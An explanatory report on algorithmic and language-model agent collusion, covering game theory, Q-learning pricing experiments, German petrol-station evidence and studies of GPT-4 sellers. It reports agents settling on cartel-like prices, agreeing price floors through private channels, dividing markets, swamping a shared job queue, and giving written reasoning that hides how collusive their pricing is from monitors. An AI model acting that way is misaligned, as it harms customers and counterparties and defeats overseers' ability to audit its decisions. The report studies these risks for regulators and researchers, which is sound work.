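# How interacting AI agents defeat rules: collusion, races to the bottom and systemic risk

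## How can agents that each follow a rule defeat it together?

An AI agent is a software system that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Companies use agents to set prices, trade shares and write code, and as agents spread, they interact more with one another. These interactions can go wrong even when each agent does what its owner asked and breaks no rule. In the standard example, several shops each use an agent to set prices and tell it to earn as much as it can. The agents send no messages and make no agreement, yet every shop ends up charging the same high price, and customers pay what they would if the shops had formed a cartel.

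Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that put three to eight agents into a Bertrand game, a textbook model in which sellers compete by setting prices. Each agent paid the same wholesale price and sought only its own profit. With a private channel, the agents began to collude almost at once and had agreed on price floors by the third round. Without any direct channel, they still matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public listings board. Matching prices alone is weak evidence of collusion, because sellers with identical costs would also charge identical prices under fierce competition. Price levels would distinguish the two, but Anthropic doesn't report them, only its own judgement that the agents colluded.

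There is firmer evidence from German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) summarises research which found that, in places with two competing stations, margins rose after both had adopted the software but not when only one had. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) puts the increase at roughly 36% in markets of two or three stations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives 28% for markets of two, a figure from the 2020 working paper on the same stations. A regulator who watched the software at a station whose competitor had not adopted it would probably have found nothing wrong.

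### What a rule takes for granted

A rule is any constraint that someone imposes to secure an outcome. It can be a law, a market design, a platform's terms or an instruction to an agent. Obeying the rule produces that outcome only if certain assumptions about the parties hold, and these assumptions are usually unwritten. For example, a ban on price agreements keeps prices low only if sellers who have no agreement undercut each other.

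A rule can depend on assumptions that nobody has written down, as long as practical limits keep them true. *Structural Rights in Privacy* (Surden, 2007) describes "latent structural constraints", which are physical or technological barriers that regulate conduct alongside the law. For example, most restaurants let people cancel bookings, and this works because calling every restaurant in town is a nuisance. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI assistant could reserve a table at all of them within minutes and let its user decide later. Each booking would follow the restaurant's terms, but with enough such assistants the booking system would stop working.

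Agents put four assumptions in particular under strain:

- Independent decisions. Rules for markets suppose that each seller makes up its own mind. Agents that watch and answer each other's prices can arrive at tacit collusion, which is collusion that rests on each party's reactions to the others, without an agreement or messages.
- Differing behaviour. A bank can keep most of its deposits lent out because its customers want their money on different days. Agents built on one model vary much less than people do. When Anthropic set 30 of them to build a game together, 18 gave their branch of the code exactly the same name.
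- Human speed. Anthropic also had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, they installed programs that asked for a slot 30 times a second, and one run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. No supervisor reading requests one at a time could have kept up.
- An identifiable agreement or intent. Antitrust law generally requires an agreement, as *Who Leads and Who Collects* notes, and it is unclear who should be liable when no human formed an intent to collude.

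### One table, two readings

A small game shows how agents that follow a rule can still produce an outcome the rule-maker did not want. Two agents, A and B, each choose once whether to hold back or compete hard, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B holds back | B competes hard |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 10, 10 | 2, 15 |
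| A competes hard | 15, 2 | 6, 6 |

If B holds back, A gets 10 by holding back and 15 by competing hard. If B competes hard, A gets 2 by holding back and 6 by competing hard. So A does better by competing hard whatever B does. The table is symmetrical, so the same is true for B. Both therefore compete hard, and each gets 6.

Economists call this a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. No other cell qualifies. From 10 each, either agent can move to 15, and from 15 and 2, the agent with 2 can move to 6. The game is a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, and its sting is that both agents would prefer 10 each to the 6 each they get. Better communication does not help, as *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) explains, because both players already know everything relevant and each has reason to compete hard whatever the other promises.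 (Agents that meet again and again have more options, since each can punish tomorrow what the other does today.)

The same table can describe a market, where holding back means keeping the price high and competing hard means undercutting. The sellers earn 6 each in the competitive outcome and 10 each in the monopoly outcome, which has the largest joint profit in the table (20, against 17 or 12). The rule-maker wants both sellers to compete hard. The table leaves out the customers. If they lose 12 when both sellers move from the low price to the high one, society as a whole is 4 worse off, because the sellers gain only 8 between them.

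The same game can describe a fishery, with A and B as two boats on one lake. Holding back means taking a light catch that leaves enough fish to breed, and competing hard means taking as much as the nets will hold. Here the rule-maker wants both boats to hold back, and so do the people who will want fish next year. But the equilibrium is still for both to compete hard. That protected customers in the market, but here it empties the lake.

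The payoffs are the same in both readings, but the welfare of people outside the game differs. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* (2026) uses this difference to define collusion. The agents must sustain payoffs above the Nash level, backed by retaliation against any agent that deviates, while a third party is worse off than at the Nash equilibrium. This definition covers high prices but not light fishing. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) instead lets an outside party, such as a platform's operator, decide which joint actions count as harmful. Under both definitions, an agent cannot tell from its own payoffs alone whether it is conserving fish or colluding on prices.

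### Why a cooperative disposition is no cure

Training agents only to be cooperative could lead both to hold back, if each gives enough weight to the other's payoff. Suppose each agent counts its own payoff in the table in full and adds a fraction *w* of the other's. If B holds back, A values holding back at 10 + 10*w* and competing hard at 15 + 2*w*, so it prefers to hold back once *w* exceeds 5/8. If B competes hard, A values holding back at 2 + 15*w* and competing hard at 6 + 6*w*, so it prefers to hold back once *w* exceeds 4/9. Two agents that each give the other's payoff two-thirds of the weight of their own will therefore both hold back, and the equilibrium payoff is 10 each.

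On the lake, this is what the rule-maker hoped for. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) cites a similar result: when contracts cannot cover every eventuality, no mechanism fully closes the gap between selfish play and the best joint outcome, but agents that weigh the group's welfare can. In the market, the same two-thirds weight leaves customers facing a cartel. The developer of a general-purpose model may not know which of the two jobs a buyer will give it.

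Commitment devices can also enable both beneficial cooperation and collusion. Suppose A can bind itself to hold back if, and only if, B does. B then gets 10 if it holds back and 6 if it doesn't, so it holds back. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* presents such a conditional commitment as a solution to the Prisoner's Dilemma, and it works for price-fixers as well as for boats. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of mechanisms that sustain cooperation between language models, warns that cooperation among agents that disregard everyone else can amount to collusion.

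*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* still proposes that large and widely shared gains in the ability to cooperate do more good than harm overall, even though societies forbid some kinds of cooperation, such as students sharing answers in an exam or firms coordinating their prices. It argues that cooperation directly benefits those who cooperate, while harm to outsiders is a secondary effect, and that larger cooperative groups have tended to win out over parasitic ones in biological and human history. This conclusion depends heavily on the gains being widely shared. When two retailers have capable agents and their thousands of shoppers have none, the harm to outsiders may well be larger than the benefit to the retailers.

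### A taxonomy of multi-agent failures

Hammond and colleagues give the broadest survey of these problems in a report that the Cooperative AI Foundation published in February 2025. They sort failures by whether anyone wanted the agents to cooperate and by how much their goals overlap.

Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents that share a goal. To illustrate it, researchers trained one language model on American driving conventions, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian conventions, under which they pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

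Conflict is a failure to cooperate among agents whose goals differ but leave room for mutual gain. It includes any outcome that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. Six each on the lake is therefore conflict, even without violence. An outcome of 15 and 2 is not, even though it is less fair, because every alternative in the table gives less to the boat that gets 15.

Collusion is cooperation that the rule-maker did not want, such as the outcome of 10 each in the market. Sellers often collude in secret, but they don't have to.

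More capable AI should reduce miscoordination considerably, since agents that communicate and reason well can settle on a convention. Hammond and colleagues don't expect the same for conflict and collusion, which more capable agents may make worse. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents from outside, goes further and claims that agents will drift into both whenever they have an incentive to, regardless of safety training. This is too strong as a general claim, because training that raised *w* from zero to two-thirds would change those incentives. The problem is that it would change them in the market as well as on the lake.

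Alongside the three failure modes, Hammond and colleagues list seven risk factors that can bring them about:

- Information asymmetries: one agent knows something that another does not, which invites deception and failed bargains.
- Network effects: a small change in the agents, or in who connects to whom, transforms the behaviour of the whole group.
- Selection pressures: training, competition and users' choices favour agents with undesirable traits.
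- Destabilising dynamics: agents that adapt to one another set off feedback loops that nobody can predict.
- Commitment and trust: agents miss mutual gains because they cannot make credible promises, or use the power to commit for threats.
- Emergent agency: a collection of harmless systems acquires goals or abilities that none of its members has.
- Multi-agent security: groups of agents open up new ways to attack and new things to attack.

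The taxonomy gives no probabilities. Hammond and colleagues call for new methods to assess how likely and how severe the risks are, and they wrote in 2025 that most of the risks had not yet emerged. The evidence is also uneven. On emergent agency, they draw mostly on simpler AI systems and on animals such as termites, and they knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those built on language models. The categories also overlap. They list the German petrol stations under collusion, selection pressures and emergent agency.

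### Collusion, destructive competition and systemic failure

It helps people who write or enforce rules to sort the cases where agents defeat a rule together according to what would happen if a single agent behaved differently.

Under collusion, the agents hold back where the rule-maker wanted them to compete. An agent that starts competing gains at once, moving from 10 to 15, so something must be stopping it, and a regulator can look for whatever that is. In destructive competition, the agents compete where the rule-maker wanted restraint. The result is often a race to the bottom, in which each party lowers some standard to gain on the others until all of them, or the people around them, are worse off. An agent that reforms by itself does little good, and because it drops from 6 to 2, it may not stay in business.

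Systemic failure can be explained without the table. The agents may have no conflict or common interest, and may not even know of each other. They fail together because they are alike, as with the 18 identical branch names, or because one agent's error becomes the next one's input. Replacing one agent changes little if thousands of copies of it remain.

A remedy for one of these patterns can help or hurt with another, as variety among agents shows. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that two language-model agents settled on prices about 22% above the one-round Nash level when both gave heavy weight to future profits. When the researchers paired a language-model agent with one that used Q-learning, a simpler trial-and-error method, neither could make sense of the other's signals. The two never reached lasting collusion within 1,000 periods, and prices stayed near the competitive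 level. A competition authority would welcome that mixture, and so would anyone worried about thousands of agents making the same mistake. But if the same two agents ran the fishing boats, they would presumably fail to settle on light catches for the same reason.

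## How do simple pricing algorithms learn to keep prices high?

In the payoff table of the previous section, a seller that undercuts earns 15 instead of 10. If the sellers compete only once, nothing offsets that gain. But if they compete every day, undercutting today can set off a price war tomorrow, which may cost the seller more than it gained by undercutting.

### When the threat of a price war is enough

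The threat works only if a seller values later profits enough. Economists measure this with a discount factor, δ, which lies between 0 and 1. A profit of 1 in the next round is worth δ today, a profit of 1 in the round after that is worth δ², and so on. A seller with a δ of 0 cares only about the current round, and one with a δ close to 1 is very patient.

Suppose both sellers keep their prices high until one of them undercuts, and from then on both compete hard for ever. Economists call this strategy grim trigger. As long as nobody undercuts, each seller earns 10 a round, which is worth 10/(1 − δ) in total. A seller that undercuts earns 15 once and 6 in every later round, which is worth 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ). Keeping the price high is at least as good if

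10/(1 − δ) ≥ 15 + 6δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 10 ≥ 15 − 9δ, so δ must be at least (15 − 10)/(15 − 6) = 5/9. The numerator is the immediate gain from a deviation, which is any move away from the pattern the others follow. The denominator is the deviator's profit minus the profit in a price war. The threat of a price war is believable because a seller that raises its price alone during the war reduces its profit from 6 to 2.

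A shorter price war can also deter undercutting if the sellers are more patient. One round is never enough with the payoffs in this table, because it costs the deviator at most 4 and undercutting gains 5. Two rounds are enough if 4δ + 4δ² ≥ 5, which requires δ to be at least about 0.72.

Many real sellers easily exceed these thresholds. A shop that resets its prices daily and discounts future profits by 5% a year has a daily δ of about 0.9999. Speed also helps keep prices high. Clark and Ershov (2023) point out in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* that when software detects undercutting and responds quickly, the undercutter has little time to profit.

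Patience makes a high price possible but doesn't guarantee it, because competing hard in every round is also an equilibrium, however patient the sellers are. Two managers could agree on the high price by talking, but two programs that cannot communicate and start with no knowledge of the market would have to find both the high price and the threat that deters undercutting by trial and error.

### How Q-learning works

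Most of the early experiments used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a row for each situation and a column for each action. Each cell holds an estimate, Q, of the total discounted profit from taking that action in that situation and choosing well afterwards. In a pricing game, the situation can simply be the prices that both sellers charged in the last round. Every round then runs as follows:

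1. The program looks up the row for last round's prices.
2. It usually charges the price with the highest estimate in that row, but sometimes it charges a random price to gather information.
3. It observes its profit and the price its rival has just charged.
4. It revises the one cell it used: new Q = (1 − α) × old Q + α × (profit + δ × the highest Q in the new row).

The learning rate, α, sets how much weight the latest experience gets. Suppose α is 0.1 and δ is 0.9, and both sellers charged the high price last round. In the row for that situation, the program's estimate is 90 for undercutting and 89 for keeping the price high, so it undercuts. It earns 15 but moves to a row where the best estimate is only 70, because its rival tends to respond with low prices. The new estimate for undercutting is 0.9 × 90 + 0.1 × (15 + 0.9 × 70) = 88.8. That is below 89, so the next time both sellers have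 charged the high price, the program will keep its price high. It has begun to learn that undercutting doesn't pay, without any instructions about punishment in its code.

With enough exploration, Q-learning is guaranteed to find the best policy in an environment that stays the same. In a pricing game, a rival that is also learning keeps changing the environment, so the guarantee doesn't hold and researchers have to run the programs to see what they learn.

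### The experiment that started the debate

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated a market in which two programs set prices for competing sellers of similar products. The cheaper seller attracted more customers, but not all of them. Each program chose among 15 prices, from just below the competitive price (the one-round Nash level) to just above the monopoly price. The programs remembered both prices from the previous round, so each program's table had 225 rows and 3,375 cells. They began by choosing prices at random and did so less often over time. In the main setting, the chance of a random price was 67% after 100,000 rounds and about 2% after a million.

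Calvano and colleagues measured the outcome with a profit index, which is the sellers' average profit minus the competitive profit, divided by the monopoly profit minus the competitive profit. The index is 0% under full competition and 100% under a perfect cartel. Across 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration, it ranged from 70% to 90%, and in the main setting it was about 85%. In the payoff table, 85% would mean that each seller earns 9.4.

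High profits alone don't establish collusion, since the programs might just have learned badly. An earlier simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak raised this doubt because its programs restricted output even when they had no memory and no concern for the future, and so had no way to punish a rival. Calvano and colleagues therefore waited until their programs had finished learning, forced one to cut its price for a single round, and then let both carry on to see how the other would respond.

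The rival responded by cutting its own price. Where both had been charging 1.78, for example, the rival dropped to about 1.54, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices then climbed back, in most cases within five to seven rounds. The forced cut lowered the deviator's discounted profit by 3–4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases. The rival's response was therefore enforcement, meaning that it made deviation unprofitable. The programs never learned grim trigger, which punishes a deviation permanently, because sooner or later one of them would have tried a low price at random and both would have been stuck in a price war.

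Removing the means of enforcement also lowered profits, roughly as theory predicts. Programs without memory earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. When Calvano and colleagues lowered δ to 0.35, the index fell to 16%, and the coarse price grid alone could account for about 12 of those 16 points. That δ is below the grim-trigger threshold for this market, which is about 0.4 when calculated like the 5/9 above.

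Collusion weakened with more sellers, but not by much. The index was 64% with three sellers and 56% with four. Collusion weakened most when a seller entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 60%, punishments became mild, and a sizeable share of deviations were profitable.

The experiment's main weakness is how long the programs took to learn. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 rounds to settle, which would take eight years at one round every five minutes. Profits began to rise much earlier, and a company could train its program in a simulator first. But what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the index dropped from 85% to about 20%. It then recovered to somewhat below 85% in less than a tenth of the original learning time.

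*Artificial Collusion*, a critique in *Management Science*, argues that such results give competition agencies little reason for alarm. Q-learning reaches collusion too slowly to matter to a firm, and in the experiments all competitors use the same algorithm with the same settings and start at the same moment. Firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely. This is a good objection to treating Q-learning as a model of commercial pricing software, but it is weaker against the mechanism itself, because a method that learns faster could find the same punishments sooner.

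### High prices from poor learning

Other researchers have found high prices among learners that don't punish rivals for undercutting. In *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, Abada and Lambin (2023) simulated programs that buy and sell a storable good, and applied the model to batteries on an electricity market. The programs quickly reached decisions that looked collusive. Abada and Lambin attribute this to imperfect exploration rather than sophistication. A program that tries undercutting a few times at bad moments and then stops experimenting never discovers that undercutting would have been profitable. Abada and Lambin also found that a regulator could improve the outcome by intervening while the programs were still learning, which would make little sense against a stable cartel.

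However, too little exploration does not explain the results of the pricing experiment well, because the profit index tended to be highest when the programs explored a lot and learned slowly.

Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, describe a subtler failure, which they call spontaneous coupling. Their learners play a Prisoner's Dilemma like the one in the payoff table. They have no memory of past rounds, only one running estimate for each action. With the numbers from the table, and learners that care only about the current round, the process goes like this:

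1. Both hold back and earn 10, so each learner's estimate for holding back settles near 10.
2. One of them experiments with competing hard, earns 15, and switches to it.
3. The other soon does better by competing hard as well. Both now earn 6, and their estimates for competing hard slide down towards 6.
4. Neither has tried holding back much in the meantime, so that estimate is still close to 10. Once the estimate for competing hard falls below it, both return to holding back at nearly the same time.

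The cycle then starts again, and the learners cooperate most of the time. They experiment independently, but their estimates move together because each one's payoff depends on what both do. Each therefore compares its payoff when both cooperate with its payoff when both compete. It rarely compares its own two actions while the other's behaviour stays the same, which is the comparison that matters.

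The trap arises because the learner updates its two estimates at different speeds. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that learners that update all their estimates at the same speed avoid it. A learner can do this by working out, after each round, what the other action would have earned. In the payoff table, competing hard always earns more in any given round, so such a learner would soon stop holding back. A market's designer can help by giving participants enough information to do the calculation.

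Coupling can't fully explain the pricing experiment either, because programs without memory earned little there and rivals did respond to price cuts. But coupling can keep prices high without punishment, so a regulator who looked for retaliation among coupled learners would find none, even though customers were overpaying.

### Two routes to high profits in a trading market

Both explanations, punishment and faulty learning, appear together in a simulated financial market. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) studied speculators that have private information about an asset and use reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning. The more aggressively these speculators trade on their information, the more they move the price against themselves, so holding back here means placing smaller orders.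 The programs sustained profits above the competitive level without agreement, communication or intent, and they made the market less efficient.

One method is a price-trigger strategy, in which algorithms trade aggressively for a time after a price move that suggests one of them has stopped cooperating. Dou and colleagues found this strategy when investors who pay little attention to information were very common and there was little random trading. The second condition makes sense because random orders would hide the price move caused by a speculator that stops cooperating.

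Under other conditions the profits came from what Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Sometimes an aggressive order does badly only because random trades moved the price the wrong way. The program lowers its estimate of the order and stops placing it, so it never gathers the evidence that would correct the mistake. It does correct overestimates, because it repeats an order that did well by luck and the estimate soon falls back to the true value. Over time the program drops too many aggressive orders and trades cautiously. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) forced Q-learners to deviate and found punishment in the pricing game but over-pruning bias in trading.

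Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to calling any of this "collusion", because colluding means having a secret agreement and the speculators have no agreement or intent. This is a fair complaint about ordinary usage, though tacit collusion needs no agreement. The objection is stronger for over-pruning, which would not count even as tacit collusion because no trader punishes another. Counterparties lose money whether traders over-prune or rely on price triggers, but the remedies differ. A better learning method should fix over-pruning, but it might make a trader that relies on price triggers more effective.

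### High prices without threats or mistakes

So far, high prices have come either from threats or from learners that fail to optimise. Calvano and colleagues thought that firms would quickly dismiss algorithms of the latter kind, which would leave threats as the proper concern of antitrust law. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, prove that there is a third possibility. Their theorem makes these assumptions:

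- Two sellers without production costs serve a market in which total demand is fixed, whatever the price. The monopoly price is therefore the highest price allowed, which the model sets at 1.
- The sellers choose from at least 20 evenly spaced prices, round after round, and each can see the odds with which the other picks its prices. The cheaper seller takes the whole market, and equal prices split it. (A variant leaves the dearer seller some customers, provided that buyers are sensitive enough to price.)
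- Seller A commits to a no-regret algorithm. This means that, whatever B does, A's average profit in the long run is at least as high as the best single price would have earned in hindsight.
- Seller B then uses any algorithm that earns it at least as much as picking prices uniformly at random would.

Under these assumptions, both sellers earn a fixed fraction of the monopoly revenue, and the average price is a fixed fraction of the monopoly price. That fraction doesn't shrink as the price grid gets finer, whereas the competitive price falls towards zero.

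Suppose seller B ignores seller A and picks a random price between 0 and 1 every round. If A charges *p*, it makes the sale with probability 1 − *p*, when B's price is higher, and earns *p*(1 − *p*) on average. This is highest at *p* = 1/2, so a no-regret algorithm will end up charging about that. A then earns 1/4 a round. B sells only when its own price is below 1/2, and earns 1/8. The customer pays 3/8 on average, whereas competition would have brought the price close to zero.

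B could earn more for a while by always charging slightly less than 1/2 and taking every sale, but A's algorithm would then lower its price too. B's occasional high prices make it worthwhile for A to stay at 1/2. Yet B never reacts to anything A does, so it can't be threatening A. A reacts only by charging whatever would have earned it the most against B's past prices.

B can do better than random pricing by choosing the odds of each price carefully. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best odds for grids of up to 200 prices, and the average price came to about 74% of the monopoly price. The proof's lower bound on B's profit is much weaker, at just under 1% of the monopoly revenue. Assuming fixed demand also makes the result look stronger than it would be in a real market, where customers buy less as prices rise.

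Even so, a rule that bans only threats would allow both sellers' algorithms, because neither contains a punishment. A's is an ordinary learning algorithm, and B's is a fixed list of prices and odds. The firms may also have little reason to replace them. If A's algorithm meets a stricter condition called no swap regret, the pair can form an equilibrium in which neither seller would gain appreciably by switching to any other algorithm, including one that makes threats.

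No swap regret means that A could not have done better in hindsight by replacing every use of any one price it charged with another price. Other economists had proposed this condition as a test of competitive conduct, because prices fall to the competitive level when both sellers meet it. The theorem shows that it is not enough for one seller to meet it. In the simple case above, B fails the test badly, since it would have gained by swapping each price above 1/2 for one just below. A rule that required both sellers to pass the test would therefore catch B, but a ban on threats would not.

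### The evidence from German petrol stations

Simulations can't show whether any of this happens in real markets. The best field evidence comes from *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024), the German petrol study from the previous section. Germany requires petrol stations to disclose their prices, which gives researchers a detailed record and pricing software complete data on local rivals' prices.

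The record doesn't show which stations use the software, so Assad and colleagues inferred it from four markers: how often a station changes its price in a day, how fast it responds to competitors, and how its prices react to crude oil shocks and to local weather. For each marker, they found the week when it changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changes fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified. Most of these changes happened in the summer of 2017, around the time suppliers were advertising the software as widely available.

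Simply comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because a station might adopt for reasons that also affect its margins. Assad and colleagues therefore used an instrument, a variable that predicts adoption but should not affect margins in any other way. They chose the share of a brand's stations that had adopted, because headquarters often help their stations pay for new technology. Clark and Ershov report that, by this method, adoption raised margins by about 15% overall.

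Margins rose only at stations with a local rival, which counts against the idea that the software simply got better at judging what customers would pay. In markets of two or three stations, margins rose only if every station had adopted the software. Clark and Ershov put that rise at almost 40% compared with markets where no station had adopted it. The Marketing Science Institute's summary of a talk by Ershov gives 30% (MSI, 2024), so the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

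Stations in these markets, where every station had adopted a pricing algorithm, also became more likely to respond immediately to a rival's price cut with a cut of their own, but no more likely to follow a price rise. This resembles the punishment in the simulations, but stations competing for customers would normally do the same, so the evidence for collusion is mainly the rise in margins.

That argument has gaps. A station can change its pricing habits for reasons other than new software, and requiring two breaks within four weeks reduces the risk of confusing the two but doesn't remove it. If a brand's headquarters changed its pricing strategy in the same months as it introduced the software, the instrumental-variable estimate of the software's effect would also include the effect of the new strategy. Clark and Ershov stress that they know of no direct evidence of wrongdoing by any software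 company or petrol brand.

Nobody outside the industry can see which program each station runs, and this is the largest gap in the evidence. Harrington (2024) notes that many German stations adopted software from a single supplier, a2i Systems. If local rivals shared a supplier, margins might have risen because one company's program was setting prices for competing stations, rather than because separate programs had learned not to undercut each other. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities take a census of petrol-pricing software to find out.

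## Do language-model agents collude when left to trade?

A shop using Q-learning would have to let its program charge bad prices for a very long time before the program learned anything useful. A language-model agent, which uses a large language model to make decisions, skips this stage because the model already contains a good deal of information about selling. Its owner can put it to work with a few lines of instructions in ordinary English, called a prompt. Changing the wording of the prompt can change the price, a complication that Q-learning didn't have.

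Delta, Virgin Atlantic and the Chinese second-hand marketplace Xianyu have begun to use such tools, according to *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024). But most of the evidence on collusion still comes from simulated markets, as Ren, Zhang and colleagues point out in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026).

### Two sellers and two prompts

Fish and colleagues put language-model agents into the market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. Two sellers, each with a cost of 1 per unit, set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. The competitive price is 1.47 and the monopoly price is 1.92. Before each decision, an agent receives both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 rounds, along with the plans and insights it wrote in the previous round. It is not told the demand formula or that its rival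 is a program, and it cannot send messages.

Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 for their main runs after testing five models, each as the only seller in a market. The test matters because a model that couldn't price well alone might charge too much out of incompetence rather than collusion. GPT-4 came close to the monopoly price in all three of its test runs, and none of the other four models did so in any run. Claude 2.1 twice refused to set prices at all.

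Fish and colleagues then compared two prompts. Both made the user's long-run profit the top priority and encouraged the agent to explore different strategies. The profit prompt added that the agent should not take actions "which undermine profitability". The undercutting prompt instead contained a reminder that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither prompt mentioned cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

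In the last 50 rounds of 21 runs per prompt, both prompts led to prices above the competitive level. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69 and the average profit works out to about 55% on the previous section's profit index, where 0% is full competition and 100% is a perfect cartel. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and profits came close to 100%. Q-learning took 850,000 rounds to settle at a similar level.

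The agents already knew the information in the reminder about undercutting. When Fish and colleagues asked agents with each prompt whether a lower price usually sells more, the agents answered yes 20 times out of 20. So the wording probably changed what the agents attended to, rather than what they knew. Wording outside the prompt can also matter. In an experiment that Ren and colleagues summarise, a rival shifted an agent's pricing by changing how the agent's market data was presented, without changing the numbers.

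Because GPT-4 is now an old model, Fish and colleagues repeated the profit-prompt runs with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit index was about 43%. The medians were 1.72 and about 60%, which suggests that a few runs pulled the average profit down by pricing above the level that maximizes a cartel's profit. GPT-5.2 therefore colluded less profitably than GPT-4 had, but it was still far from competing.

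Fish and colleagues also tried to make the agents less patient. In a variant of the undercutting prompt, they replaced the long-run goal with a statement that profit received sooner is always better than profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. They take this as a sign that the high prices are robust, but the test is weak. A shop that discounts future profits by 5% a year also prefers its money sooner, yet still has good reason to avoid a price war. The prompt gave no discount rate, so a perfectly rational seller could have read it and kept its price high.

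### What the agents' plans reveal

These runs directly show only prices and profits. To explain them, Fish and colleagues examined the agents' written plans, evidence that a Q-learning table can't provide.

Of the 88,419 sentences in the plans, 239 mentioned a price war. An automated comparison of meanings put 221 of those closer to avoiding a price war than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents with the profit prompt, and those agents also charged more. That is only a correlation, so Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation to an early round, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it choose a price again. Across 3,024 trials, the new prices were 0.039 higher on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered prices by 0.038. They erased the notes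 in both cases, so the erasure can't explain why prices moved in opposite directions.

The experiment is good evidence that the text of a plan affects the price. It is weaker evidence that worry about price wars caused the high prices in the original runs, since fewer than 0.3% of the sentences mentioned one and the implanted sentences closed only a small part of the gap. Fish and colleagues call price-war concerns a contributing factor, which seems about right. (Whether a rival would really have started a price war is a separate matter.)

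A plan can also leave out much of what determines the price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper, tested this in the same market with a small open model from the DeepSeek-R1 family, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers collected the moments when an agent's choice had most raised or lowered expected future profits, and compared the model's internal activity in the two groups. They then used the difference to push that activity in either direction while the model reasoned. A strong push one way lowered the profit index to 1%, and a strong push the other way raised it to 78%. Yet when the same model judged the written reasoning for signs of collusion, its average estimate stayed between 32% and 34%. A panel of seven models, including that one, tracked the change no better.

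*Faithful yet Collusive*, another study that Ren and colleagues summarise, also found that a model's stated reasoning can differ from how it sets prices, so an innocent-looking plan is poor evidence that an agent is competing. The most collusive model stated its intent to cooperate, although its reasoning was otherwise an unreliable guide to its decisions. The model whose reasoning most faithfully reflected its decisions still kept prices above the competitive level.

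### When sellers can talk

Messages between sellers are much better evidence of collusion than private plans, because they can contain an agreement. In the first round of Anthropic's pricing game, one agent with access to a private channel wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would cover which niches. The agents soon agreed on price floors. These messages showed the collusion directly, whereas Anthropic had to infer it from prices when the agents had only a public listings board.

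Agents can fail to cooperate even when they can communicate. Anthropic had agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which they could talk to each other. They all settled on the same strategy and then defected at the same time, which ruined their joint payoff.

Agrawal and colleagues (2025) compared sellers who could message one another with sellers who couldn't in a continuous double auction, a market where buyers and sellers can post offers at any time and trade when two offers meet. According to Ren and colleagues, the sellers colluded much more when they could exchange messages. Theory predicts this, because sellers who can't talk have to find a common high price by trial and error. The pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues allowed no messages, so it may understate how much agents would collude if they had email accounts. Fish and colleagues also make this point, citing a test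 by the company Andon Labs in which models used other channels to collude.

### Bids and quantities

Buyers can collude too, by bidding low. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item they valued equally, with the higher bidder winning and paying its own bid. If the agents competed, both would bid the full value and earn nothing. If both bid almost nothing and shared the wins, each would earn about half the item's value per round on average.

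Again the outcome depended on one clause of the prompt, and neither version of it would look suspicious to a lawyer. Agents told that lower bids mean lower payments earned 11.5% of the item's value per round, while agents told that higher bids are more likely to win earned 0.6%. There were only 12 runs with each prompt, but the difference is large.

Other markets have Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the total determines the price. Lin and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 in such a market, in an experiment that *Institutional AI* describes and builds on. Two firms could each make the same two products, and each had a lower cost for one of them (40 per unit, against 50 for its rival). The agents couldn't communicate, but in all ten runs with these costs they divided the market, with each firm almost monopolising the product it made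 more cheaply. Each firm often settled at about 80 units of that product and 5 of the other.

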